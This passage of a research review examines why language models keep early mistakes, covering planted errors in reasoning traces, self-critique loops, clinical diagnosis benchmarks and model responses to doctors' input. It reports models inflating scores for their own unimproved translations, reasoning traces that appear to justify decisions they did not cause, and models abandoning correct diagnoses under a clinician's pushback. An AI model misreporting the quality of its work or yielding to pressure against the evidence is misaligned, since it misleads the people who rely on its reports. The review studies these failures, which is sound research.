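| Llama-3.3-70B, thoughts only | 0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, thoughts and memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Neither change in final accuracy was significant. Each model usually worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, even when the claim appeared only in its thoughts. Explicit rejection is useful if a person or another program must be told about the error, but a model may correct an error without mentioning it.

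The percentages are also rough because each setting had only 30 items. When Chen and colleagues reran Qwen with the claim only in its thoughts, it rejected 30.0% of the claims instead of 16.7%. Before asking for an audit, they had also selected problems on which the model failed to correct the planted claim, so the results don't show how common this failure is.

To check whether repeating the claim simply drew attention to it, the researchers repeated it within Qwen's thoughts, and the model rejected it in only 23.3% of cases. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral label raised the rejection rate to between 33% and 40%. In a system message, which usually holds the developer's instructions, the rate was 70.0% when the claim was labeled "memory" but only 30.0% when the label was a nonsense word. So the system role by itself seems to have added nothing for this model. Describing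 the claim as a memory made the difference, which complicates Chen and colleagues' conclusion that message roles explain much of the failure.

Another result suggests that the location of a planted claim can also affect final answers. On maths problems that Qwen had originally solved correctly, the claim appeared in its final answer 83.3% of the time when it was planted in the model's thoughts, and at most 3.3% when it was planted in another role. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, where most final answers were right even when the claim was in the thoughts. Chen and colleagues give the 83.3% figure for only one model and one task, so it needs repeating before it can count as strong evidence.

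### Scores that rise when quality does not

A model might also keep a bad answer because it overrates its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested this on models that are now old. The models translated sentences, scored their translations and revised them for ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0 and the worst possible score was −25. For Yoruba-to-English translation, a graduate student scored 50 examples from each model before and after the revisions:

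| Model | Human score, before | Human score, after | Own score, before | Own score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

After ten rounds, the models rated their translations as almost perfect, while the human scores had barely changed.

One sentence described four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4's first version described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. The first revision called them "four healthy rats". GPT-4 raised its score to −10, while the human lowered theirs to −12. The second revision called them "four non-diabetic rats" but kept three errors: the animals were rats instead of mice, "four" was their number instead of their age in months, and they still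 had diabetes. GPT-4 gave this revision a perfect 0, while the human score returned to −11.

GPT-4 could repair this sentence when it received external feedback. A program with access to a correct translation marked the location, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. After two revisions, GPT-4 correctly translated the details about the mice, their age and their recovery, and the human score was −1.

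The rising scores don't necessarily mean that the models became more biased toward their own work, because the loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. If every translation deserves −15 but the model scores each one −10, −7 or −4 at random, the first score will average −7. After ten revisions, the best score so far will be −4 about 99% of the time, even though neither the quality of the translations nor the model's judgment has changed.

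Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. Models wrote several separate translations and picked the one they scored highest, with no revision. For LLaMA2-7B, the gap between its own score and estimated quality grew from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with the best of 32. Selecting by a noisy score was evidently enough to inflate the chosen translation's score, but selection doesn't explain why the models' scores were already too high before the first revision.

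The nearest comparison with newer models is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which models repeatedly revised their own prompts and a judge compared the resulting answers blind. Claude Opus's revised versions won 7 of 10 comparisons with the versions they replaced and lost one. Claude Sonnet's won 4 of 8 and lost 3. Most of the wins came from the first revision. The two models made only six later changes, of which the judge found two better, two worse and two indistinguishable. This resembles the older pattern in which a model accepts revisions that don't improve the result. However, six changes are very few, and the study didn't repeat Xu and colleagues' scoring over ten rounds.

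Newer systems don't always score their own work higher after revising it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI research agents reviewed and revised their own work up to three times at each stage of a project. Their self-scores generally rose when they revised ideas and experiments, but tended to stay the same or fall when they revised the written papers.

Not all models overrate their own responses. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when the supplied information is inadequate, found that GPT-4o approved 100% of its own responses, while other models approved 92% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 88% of its own responses, while other models approved 97% of them.

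Some of a model's apparent preference for its own answers may just be poor judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for how well each model judges answers in general. The preference then almost vanished on MATH500, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

### Telling the explanations apart

These experiments suggest four explanations: consistency with a past choice, message role, training data and inflated self-scores. Training data could cause any of the other three, so it isn't an alternative to them. A model trained mostly on polished answers might learn to stand by whatever it has written, to review only what users write, or to rate its own style highly.

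The other three are harder to separate because each experiment varied only some of the relevant factors. Kumaran and colleagues changed who had supposedly given the answer. Tsui changed where the text appeared, as did Chen and colleagues, but neither study separately varied what the model was told about who wrote it.

A better experiment would start with wrong answers that the model had actually given, and ask for a review in the same words every time. It would place each answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. For each location, half the prompts would say that the model wrote the answer and half that another model did. The measure would be the recovery rate, based on final answers. The explanations make different predictions:

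| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Consistency with a past choice | Fewer recoveries when the prompt names the model as the author, wherever the answer appears |
| Message role | Fewer recoveries when the answer appears in the model's earlier reply, whoever the prompt names as the author |
| Inflated self-scores, because the model finds its own errors plausible | Equally few recoveries in all four versions |

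The experiment would also need fresh attempts to distinguish entrenched answers from merely persistent ones. If message role mattered most, reviewing an answer in a new session might help even if the model knew it had written the answer.

Researchers would need two copies of the same model, one trained on examples of correction, to test the role of training data. If the training helped only by giving the model better methods, its fresh attempts should improve as much as its reviews. If it reduced entrenchment, the gap between fresh attempts and reviews should shrink. Researchers could make the same comparison after removing the internal pattern Armstrong identified, which links a model's opinions, to see whether it also makes the model keep its mistakes.

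## Reasoning traces: what happens after the first answer

A reasoning model writes out its work at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before it answers the user. It often reaches an answer well before the trace ends and spends the rest checking or redoing the work. This amounts to a self-critique loop without an outside prompt, and researchers can see what happens to the first answer by reading the rest of the trace.

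### Confirming and correcting

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. In each trace, another language model marked every line that stated an answer to the problem or left only a trivial last step. On the shirt problem, it would mark "so the original price was 96" but not "the discount is 20%". People who checked 426 of the marked answers agreed with about 94% of them.

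Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer, whether right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) similarly reports that, in over a million traces, changes of strategy partway through were rare and seldom improved accuracy, although prompting a change did help when the model was uncertain.

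The 90% figure includes confirmations of right answers, which are not a fault. Averaged over the models and problem sets, 76.8% of first answers and 79.4% of final answers were right. If right and wrong first answers were each followed by about the same number of reflections, only around a fifth of the confirmations supported a wrong answer. But the error rate fell only from 23.2% to 20.6%, a reduction of about 11% after subtracting right answers that became wrong from wrong answers that were corrected.

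That average hides large differences between the problem sets. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two:

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |

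Reflection removed two-fifths of the errors on MATH500, the easiest set, and almost none on AIME 2024. Some of the apparent recoveries may be marking mistakes, because if the marking model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, that result would usually count as a wrong first answer that the trace later corrected. This matters most on MATH500, where few first answers were wrong.

Kang and colleagues also stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, using a small detector trained to spot it. The model's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They call the loss modest, but errors rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the reflections they cut had been removing about a fifth of the errors. On MATH500, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, less than the 5.2 points that reflection seemed to add when they compared first and final answers.

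The models reflected less on the harder problems, writing an average of 3.4 answers per trace on AIME 2025 and 5.6 on MATH500. They may have stopped too early on AIME, or the problems they got wrong may have been ones they couldn't solve anyway.

Training on traces with more reflections made models more accurate, mainly by improving their first answers. Two small models scored 4.05 points higher when trained on traces with six answers than on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points.

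Kang and colleagues then varied the share of training traces that contained a recovery, from none to all of them. This made no clear difference to how well the models corrected themselves: the chance that a right answer directly followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. Tsui, by contrast, greatly reduced the blind spot of a similar model by training it on traces full of words like "Wait". But all of Kang and colleagues' training traces contained reflections, even those without a recovery, so every version of their models had learned to keep checking. Their models also had to correct their own errors, and Tsui found that models corrected few such errors.

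### Starting from a wrong step

A trace can go wrong long before it contains an answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut traces on AIME problems at the first "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a new approach, and made the model answer from what it had written so far. When this early answer was wrong, the complete trace's accuracy was 40% lower on average. A hard problem could cause both errors, but a gap remained among problems of similar difficulty.

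Their second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. They took a model's own correct write-up of a solution, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. In one version, they changed the remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10, so that one write-up derives m = 100 and n = 13 but gives m + n as 103. The model then continued the trace from the word "Alternatively".

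| Start of the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct write-up | 94.8% | 71.4% |
| Write-up with a changed answer | 28.5% | 37.0% |

Redoing one addition would have exposed the error in that example, yet most of the traces that began with a changed answer ended with a wrong answer. The gap between the rows overstates the harm because the correct write-up practically reveals the answer. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the same two models solved about 44% and 76% of the problems from these contests with nothing planted in their traces. Compared with those results, the changed answer lowered accuracy by roughly 15 and 39 points. The true drop may be larger, since Liao and colleagues could only use problems for which they had a correct solution.

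Liao and colleagues tested eight models on LaBoR, a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a wrong first step written by a small model. Seven of the models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when they had to continue from the wrong step than when they saw only the problem. The eighth and most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% of the problems either way.

With only 53 problems, those losses correspond to about two to six problems per model, so differences between models mean little. But seven models did worse and none did better, which is harder to dismiss. Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which two small models failed to recover, which probably made the average loss larger than it would be for ordinary wrong steps. And since most of the models were continuing another model's mistake, the losses are better evidence that a wrong first step misleads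 models than that models stick to their own mistakes.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted a wider range of text at the start of reasoning traces. The text was empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. Their main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and up to 2,064 questions in maths, science and coding. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy compared with a fresh attempt, with a relative drop of up to 92%.

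When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised that work on an unrelated question was unrelated, but they still tended to continue it when it appeared in their own traces. They were bad at recognising wrong solutions to the right question, even when asked. This difficulty may be enough to explain some of their failures to recover from wrong solutions, without assuming any commitment to the earlier work.

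Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 traces in which the largest model failed after a short unrelated opening. The model continued with the unrelated problem in 28 of them and stopped to re-evaluate at least once in 29. Those re-evaluations checked only its current work and never identified that it was solving the wrong problem. The critic in the shirt example made the same mistake when it only redid the multiplication.

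A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a full-length treatment of an altered question, but accuracy was still at most about half that of a fresh attempt. Tsui's "Wait" had removed most of the blind spot, perhaps because Tsui's errors were often a single line, while a complete solution with a final answer gives the model much more to undo.

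### Early guesses that prolong the reasoning

Premature closure implies that an early commitment should shorten thinking, and the students in Al Essa and colleagues' study did read faster after an early distracting finding. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that an early guess can also make a model think longer.

Three reasoning models first answered each question 64 times without reasoning, and these guesses were compared with the answer that the same model reached after reasoning in full. On letter counting, logic and competition maths, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions on which the guesses were further from the final answer. In the cases examined more closely, the models took about as long to reach their first written answer in every group, which is some evidence that the extra length was not due to harder questions.

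In one example, DeepSeek-R1 has to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". It immediately guesses two. It then spells out the word, correctly counts three, and starts doubting the count.

To test whether the guess was responsible, Dang and colleagues changed it through training. They chose 500 letter-counting questions on which a model's guesses had been close to its reasoned answers, and trained the model on false statements about those same words. Its traces then averaged 455 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 356 tokens and 89.5% after training on false statements about other words. A wrong guess made the reasoning longer and the answers worse. Training on correct statements about words the model had guessed badly had the opposite effects, but it also gave the model the answers.

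Dang and colleagues also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written an answer. This shortened the rest of the trace by 31% to 54%. Accuracy fell slightly on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. They infer that looking back at the question leads the model back to its early guess. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that a model without the question has less to check its answer against, so it stops sooner.

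These results are more compatible with premature closure than they seem. Dang and colleagues measured how far the guess was from the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer was right. Traces were longer when the guess and the reasoning disagreed than when they agreed. If both are wrong in the same way, the model may stop early, as premature closure describes. When they disagree, most of the extra text seems to be repetition, so a long trace isn't evidence that the model has considered other answers.

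On AIME 2024, the initial guesses had little effect on the final answers. Only 3.3% of DeepSeek-R1's guesses were right, but it answered 76.7% of the problems correctly after reasoning.

### The same wrong answer after full reasoning

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often a wrong guess does survive. They had a model answer without reasoning, then had it reason in full about the same question. These are the shares of wrong direct answers that came back unchanged:

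| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 26.2% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench (piecing together clues) | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 61.9% | 58.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, that is 48 of 183 errors on MMLU-Pro and 52 of 84 on MuSR. The larger model was no better at abandoning its wrong answers. The number of options probably explains some of the difference between the two benchmarks, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten and MuSR questions have fewer. A model that picks at random among the wrong options will repeat the same one more often when there are fewer to pick from.

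Shen and Yao call this "initial-answer persistence bias", but it may not be entrenchment. If the model couldn't see its first answer, the second was close to a fresh attempt, and both probably came from the same misunderstanding. Another of their results supports this. On questions where a majority vote over 20 separate attempts failed, the wrong attempts tended to give the same answer, and for many questions all of them did. A model can evidently repeat an error without having seen it. The experiments that showed or hid the first answer better distinguish entrenchment from a repeated misunderstanding.

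They also studied cases where a model changes its answer during a reasoning trace. They extracted an answer partway through, once the model was confident enough, and compared it with the final one. When the two differed, they had Qwen3-8B choose between them, without labels and in balanced order. It chose the final answer in 95.1% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 97.7% on MuSR.

This habit is harmless if later answers are usually better, and on MMLU-Pro they were. Shen and Yao's percentages imply that only the final answer was right in 26 cases and only the earlier one in 15. On MuSR, however, only the final answer was right in 16 cases and only the earlier one in 18. Further reasoning had made about as many answers wrong as it had corrected, and the model never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

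Although it seems like the reverse of anchoring, a preference for the later answer can also protect a mistake, because the later answer is the one the model currently holds. The model seems to prefer it partly because its justification is longer. Other models that compared the two traces also nearly always chose the final answer, but they did so much less often when they saw summaries of roughly equal length.

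### More thinking, same anchor

If a model's errors come from hasty judgement, letting it reason for longer should reduce them. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 invented management decisions, five for each of six biases known from research on people. The anchoring items, for example, mention an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. Seven models answered versions with and without the biasing detail, with thinking limits of 0 to 8,192 tokens, for a total of 12,350 calls.

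Kraishan scored each bias from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning that the biasing detail moved the answer as it does in people. Anchoring averaged 0.163 and appeared in all seven models. Confirmation bias scored negative in all seven, but five items were too few to establish that reliably. No model's biases became reliably smaller with more reasoning, and the reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts.

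The amount of thinking in the experiment varied much less than those limits suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens under the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 under every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and used only slightly more tokens under the higher ones. The models Kang and colleagues studied averaged between 3,800 and 9,500 tokens before their first answer. Kraishan's result is good evidence that a few hundred extra tokens don't remove anchoring, but the experiment didn't test longer reasoning.

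On the anchoring items, Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five items, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect. If the instruction did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time (p = .057). The instruction is easy to try and may well help a little. But these anchors came from the person asking, and a model might not discount its own first answer in the same way.

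### What the trace leaves out

Counting reflections assumes that a model is really checking its answer when it writes that it is, which several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through traces from three model families. The probability usually jumped at a single step and then barely moved, even though the models went on hedging and rechecking. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, in nine open-weight models, the answer often formed internally at a different point from where it appeared in the text. In the most common mismatch, the reasoning continued after the answer had formed.

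The size of the mismatch depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that researchers could read the answer to a general-knowledge question from a model's internal activity well before the trace stated it as the final answer, but that this varied with the model and the task's difficulty.

The trace can also justify a decision it did not cause. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. By altering that activity, they reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. When the behaviour changed, the trace often justified the new decision.

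A reflection that confirms an answer may be a check that found nothing wrong, or text that could not have changed the outcome. Kang and colleagues' counts don't show which. The model may also settle on an answer well before first writing it down, in which case the counts miss any ideas it tried and dropped earlier.

Experiments that alter the trace and compare final answers are less affected by this problem. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its accuracy, so at least some of the later text improved its answers. Planted errors changed many final answers, so the words in a trace, at least those near the beginning, influence what follows.

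All of these studies use test questions or invented scenarios, and none counts how often a wrong early hypothesis survives several self-reviews in the logs of a deployed agent. A coding agent that misdiagnoses a software fault may review its diagnosis many times, but it also runs tests and reads files as it goes. A count from such logs would be evidence about entrenchment only if it separated the reviews that followed new evidence from those in which the agent only reread its own notes.

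## Models diagnosing cases as the evidence arrives

Doctors usually learn about a patient piece by piece, and several studies from 2026 present cases to language models in the same way. In some of them, the model can revise its diagnosis as findings come in. The 2026 studies are the closest counterparts to the clinical studies, but they don't test intrinsic self-correction, because every new finding is external feedback. A model may drop a wrong diagnosis because of a blood test result, without finding any fault in its own reasoning.

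### Answering before the evidence is in

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, built a benchmark called MINT from 1,035 multiple-choice cases, mostly medical exam questions. They split each case into short pieces, such as the patient's age, main complaint and test results, and showed them one at a time to 11 models. In the main version, the models first saw the question and answer options and were told to wait to answer until they had enough information. After each piece, a model could wait, answer or change an earlier answer.

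More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

The models later corrected many of their wrong first answers. Fang and colleagues report that recoveries were "up to 10.6×" as frequent as harmful flips. But 10.6 is the average of the seven ratios they could calculate for the three commercial models, and those ratios range from 4.7 to 23.2. The other eight combinations of commercial model and question set had no harmful flips, so no ratio could be calculated.

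The ratio also depends on how many first answers were wrong, because it compares numbers of cases. On the MedQA questions, 20.0% of GPT-5-mini's cases were recoveries and 1.7% were harmful flips. Its first answer was right in 76.5% of cases, so it corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and abandoned about 2% of its right ones. Fang and colleagues call this self-correction, but any competent reader who guessed early and then read the rest of the case would show the same pattern.

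### Does an early answer do lasting harm?

A second version of the test says more about entrenchment. The models saw the same pieces in the same order, but the question and options came only at the end. They therefore had no earlier answer to keep, which makes this version close to a fresh attempt with all the evidence. If early answers become entrenched, models that answered early should end up less accurate. These are the results for five of the models on MedQA:

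| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Only answer, question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% |

Answering early did not lower GPT-5-mini's final score on average, but Med42-70B's final score was 10.7 points lower when it had answered early, and MedGemma-4B's was 24.6 points lower. MedGemma-4B changed its answer in only 8.4% of cases and corrected about 3% of its wrong first answers, even though it eventually saw every finding, as we would expect if its early answers had become entrenched.

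Two other differences between the versions could produce it. One is that the percentages leave out cases in which the model never gave a final answer. Claude left 21.7% of cases unanswered when the question came first and 2.0% when it came last. Counting those cases as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 73% and 89%, respectively, but that would also be misleading, because a model that gives no answer hasn't become entrenched in one. Claude's two scores therefore come from different sets of cases and can't settle the matter.

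Unanswered cases can't explain the results for the two medical models. Med42-70B answered every case in both versions. MedGemma-4B left 11.8% of cases unanswered when the question came first, but even if it had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would have been only about 40%.

The position of the question is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the question came first, a small model had to apply a question and options from several turns earlier, whereas in the other version they were in the latest message. Models were also instructed to repeat their previous answer if they chose to wait after answering, so a model could keep a wrong diagnosis by choosing "wait" each time, much as some answers in Zhang's tests stayed the same by default.

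OLMo-2-7B changed its answer in 93% of MedQA cases, yet scored 29.4% at the end, compared with 39.0% when the question came last. This suggests that something besides holding on to an answer lowered its score.

A third version could separate these explanations by showing the question first but accepting no answer until the last piece of evidence. If MedGemma-4B still scored about 32%, the position of the question would explain the low score. A score of about 57% would mean that answering early had caused it.

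Deferring the question prevents poor first answers, which matters if someone might act on them, but the benefit depends on how badly the model guesses. The largest gain that Fang and colleagues report, 62.6 points, is for Med42-70B on a set of dermatology cases, and that model almost always gave its first answer before learning anything about the patient. They also describe deferral mainly as a tool for analysis. In a real consultation, the need for a diagnosis is obvious from the start.

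### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also varied when the laboratory results appeared in the same cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5, and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. Fang and colleagues conclude that laboratory results lead models to answer too soon.

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases. The later figures were also bound to be lower, because GPT-5-mini first answered around the fourth turn on average, so it had already answered many cases before the results arrived. A better comparison would show how often it answered at turn 2 when that turn contained some other finding.

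Answering sooner did not make GPT-5-mini less accurate either. Across the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, its first answers were right 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. Laboratory results are often informative, so they may have been a good reason to answer.

The paper also states that saving the laboratory results for later can prevent a "catastrophic accuracy drop of up to 23.3%". That figure matches the difference in accuracy between Claude's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and its answers when the question came last (92.4%). The laboratory results came late in both versions, so the figure measures the effect of deferring the question, not of moving the results.

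### Following a patient through three rounds

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduces OncoRounds, a benchmark in which models must request evidence, whereas MINT provides it whether or not they ask. OncoRounds has 20 invented cases of leukaemia, lymphoma and other serious blood disorders. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the first week on a hospital ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the model requests test results and other information one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

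They tested 32 models. This is how the diagnoses changed between the first and third rounds:

| First-round diagnosis | Fully correct in the third round | Not fully correct in the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Not fully correct (323) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

Braitsch and colleagues write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" of correct ones, and take this as a sign of anchoring. But the rates are 65.6% and 49.2%, so the first is only about a third higher. "Nearly twice" would fit a comparison of the 65.6% of errors that persisted with the 34.4% that were corrected, which shows only that most errors persisted.

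The larger problem is that the grading became stricter with each round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was the full answer in the first round. By the third round, the disorder had developed into acute myeloid leukaemia, and a full answer also had to include the subtype, genetic abnormalities, risk category and failure of earlier treatment. Of the 29 models that were right in the first round, 26 "deteriorated" by the third. Several of these had correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia but left out some required details.

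In another case, the expected diagnosis stayed almost the same from the first round to the third, and all 30 models that had it right at first kept it. Many of the apparent harmful flips were therefore better diagnoses that scored lower because the standard had become harder. Entirely incorrect diagnoses fell from 107 in the first round to 73 in the third, while partly correct ones rose from 216 to 295.

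Stricter grading affects the 65.6% in the same way. A model could move from a vague diagnosis to a much more precise one and still count as having failed to recover. To measure anchoring, the researchers would need to apply one standard to both rounds and compare the third-round diagnoses with fresh attempts based on the same findings.

Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model faced the same standards. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from all six of its first-round errors and Claude Opus 4.6 from seven of eight. Qwen3 Next 80B recovered from one of 14, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none of nine. These counts are small, and stronger models may have made errors on different cases from weaker ones. Still, recovery rates vary too much to support any general claim that models find early errors hard to correct.

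### Sound explanations and missing tests

The models' requests are better evidence of premature closure. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which contained the genetic results needed to identify the exact disease and choose a treatment.

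Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), but stronger models might both request more information and diagnose better. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the lengthening conversation may also have contributed to the fall in requests. Their data can't show whether a model stopped asking because it had settled on a diagnosis or because it was handling a long transcript poorly.

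The models' explanations usually seemed sound, even though many of their diagnoses were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of the models on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning. About 91% scored at least 6, the threshold for high quality, while the average accuracy of all 32 models was only 56.3%. Models with better explanations tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56), although the paper's abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated from accuracy". An explanation can interpret the available evidence soundly without mentioning a test that the model failed to order.

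The grader also looked for errors such as anchoring and premature closure, and marked at least one in only 8.8% of the traces. It judged each trace by what the model knew at the time, and did not count incomplete testing as an error. In one marked trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was assessing a 70-year-old man with a lump on his ankle. The man was taking two drugs that prevent infections, so the model assumed he had HIV and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. He was HIV-negative and taking the drugs because of a transplant. His lymphoma had returned.

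If anchoring caused most of the 212 persistent errors, one might expect more traces like this. Their rarity fits the alternative explanation that stricter grading and missing tests account for much of the 65.6%. But a trace can leave out what determined the answer, so the low figure doesn't rule anchoring out.

### The second diagnosis

Patients can have more than one disease, and a doctor who finds the first may miss the second. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this problem using simulated patients who had one to four conditions. A model could ask up to 20 questions before naming every condition it thought the patient had. None of the six models named exactly the right set in more than 10% of these interviews.

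One of their experiments is an unusually clean test of anchoring. GPT-5.6 interviewed patients who each had two equally severe conditions. It interviewed each patient twice, and the opening complaint came from a different condition each time. It identified the condition behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other one. Each condition supplied the opening complaint once, so the difference can't be due to one being easier to recognise. Al Essa and colleagues looked for a similar order effect in students and found only weak evidence.

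Early stopping doesn't explain the loss. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions with patients who had two conditions, its list of diagnoses included only 1.3 of them on average. The additional questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. They had also told it in the prompt that the patient might have several diseases and that it should not stop after finding one.

In a separate experiment on respiratory conditions, GPT-5.6 used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 interviews. A decision tree, a simple program that chooses each question based on the previous answers, gathered more useful information about patients with two conditions in an average of 7.5 questions. However, the tree had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of patients produced by the same simulator.

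Better questions would have solved only part of the problem. In patients with two conditions, GPT-5.6 found 58% of the conditions by interviewing and 78% when given the full record. But it named exactly the right pair in only 17% of interviews and 26% of full records, because it often added conditions the patient did not have. A statistical classifier, again trained on patients from the simulator, got 79% of the pairs right from the same full records.

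Kesmen and colleagues propose that the model tracks a single hypothesis. If it treats diagnoses as competing explanations, evidence for one counts against the other, and it has little reason to investigate a second disease once the first explains the complaint. Consistent with this, GPT-5.6 found the second condition 51% of the time when the opening included symptoms that both conditions share, compared with 37% when the symptoms belonged only to the first.

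This looks more like confirmation bias than premature closure, because the model's questions continue but stay close to the favoured diagnosis. The first diagnosis was correct, so this isn't entrenchment as defined here, but the same pattern of questioning could keep a wrong diagnosis in place.

A related result comes from emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models judged urgency no better when they also had the rest of the nurse's interview than when they had only the patient's main complaint. The models may have anchored on the complaint, or they may have been unable to use the later details.

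### When the first diagnosis comes from a doctor

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied handoffs from a doctor to a model, a parallel to diagnostic momentum. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, which differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each model listed possible diagnoses for a case, either alone or after reading a doctor's list. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

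Expert lists, which always included the right diagnosis, raised the share of model lists that included it by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading lists, which left it out, lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, with effects ranging from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning to a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some of the gain from expert lists probably came from copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge.

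Norman's objection to the student experiment applies here too. If a competent doctor leaves a disease off the list, that is some evidence against it, so even a perfect reasoner who trusted the doctor would sometimes be misled. The greater danger is that a doctor could mistake the model's agreement with the expert for an independent second opinion, and so count some of the same evidence twice. The share of model lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after the model saw the expert's list.

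Lopez and colleagues then had the doctor argue against the model's diagnosis. If the diagnosis was wrong, the doctor argued for the right one, and if it was right, the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
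| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

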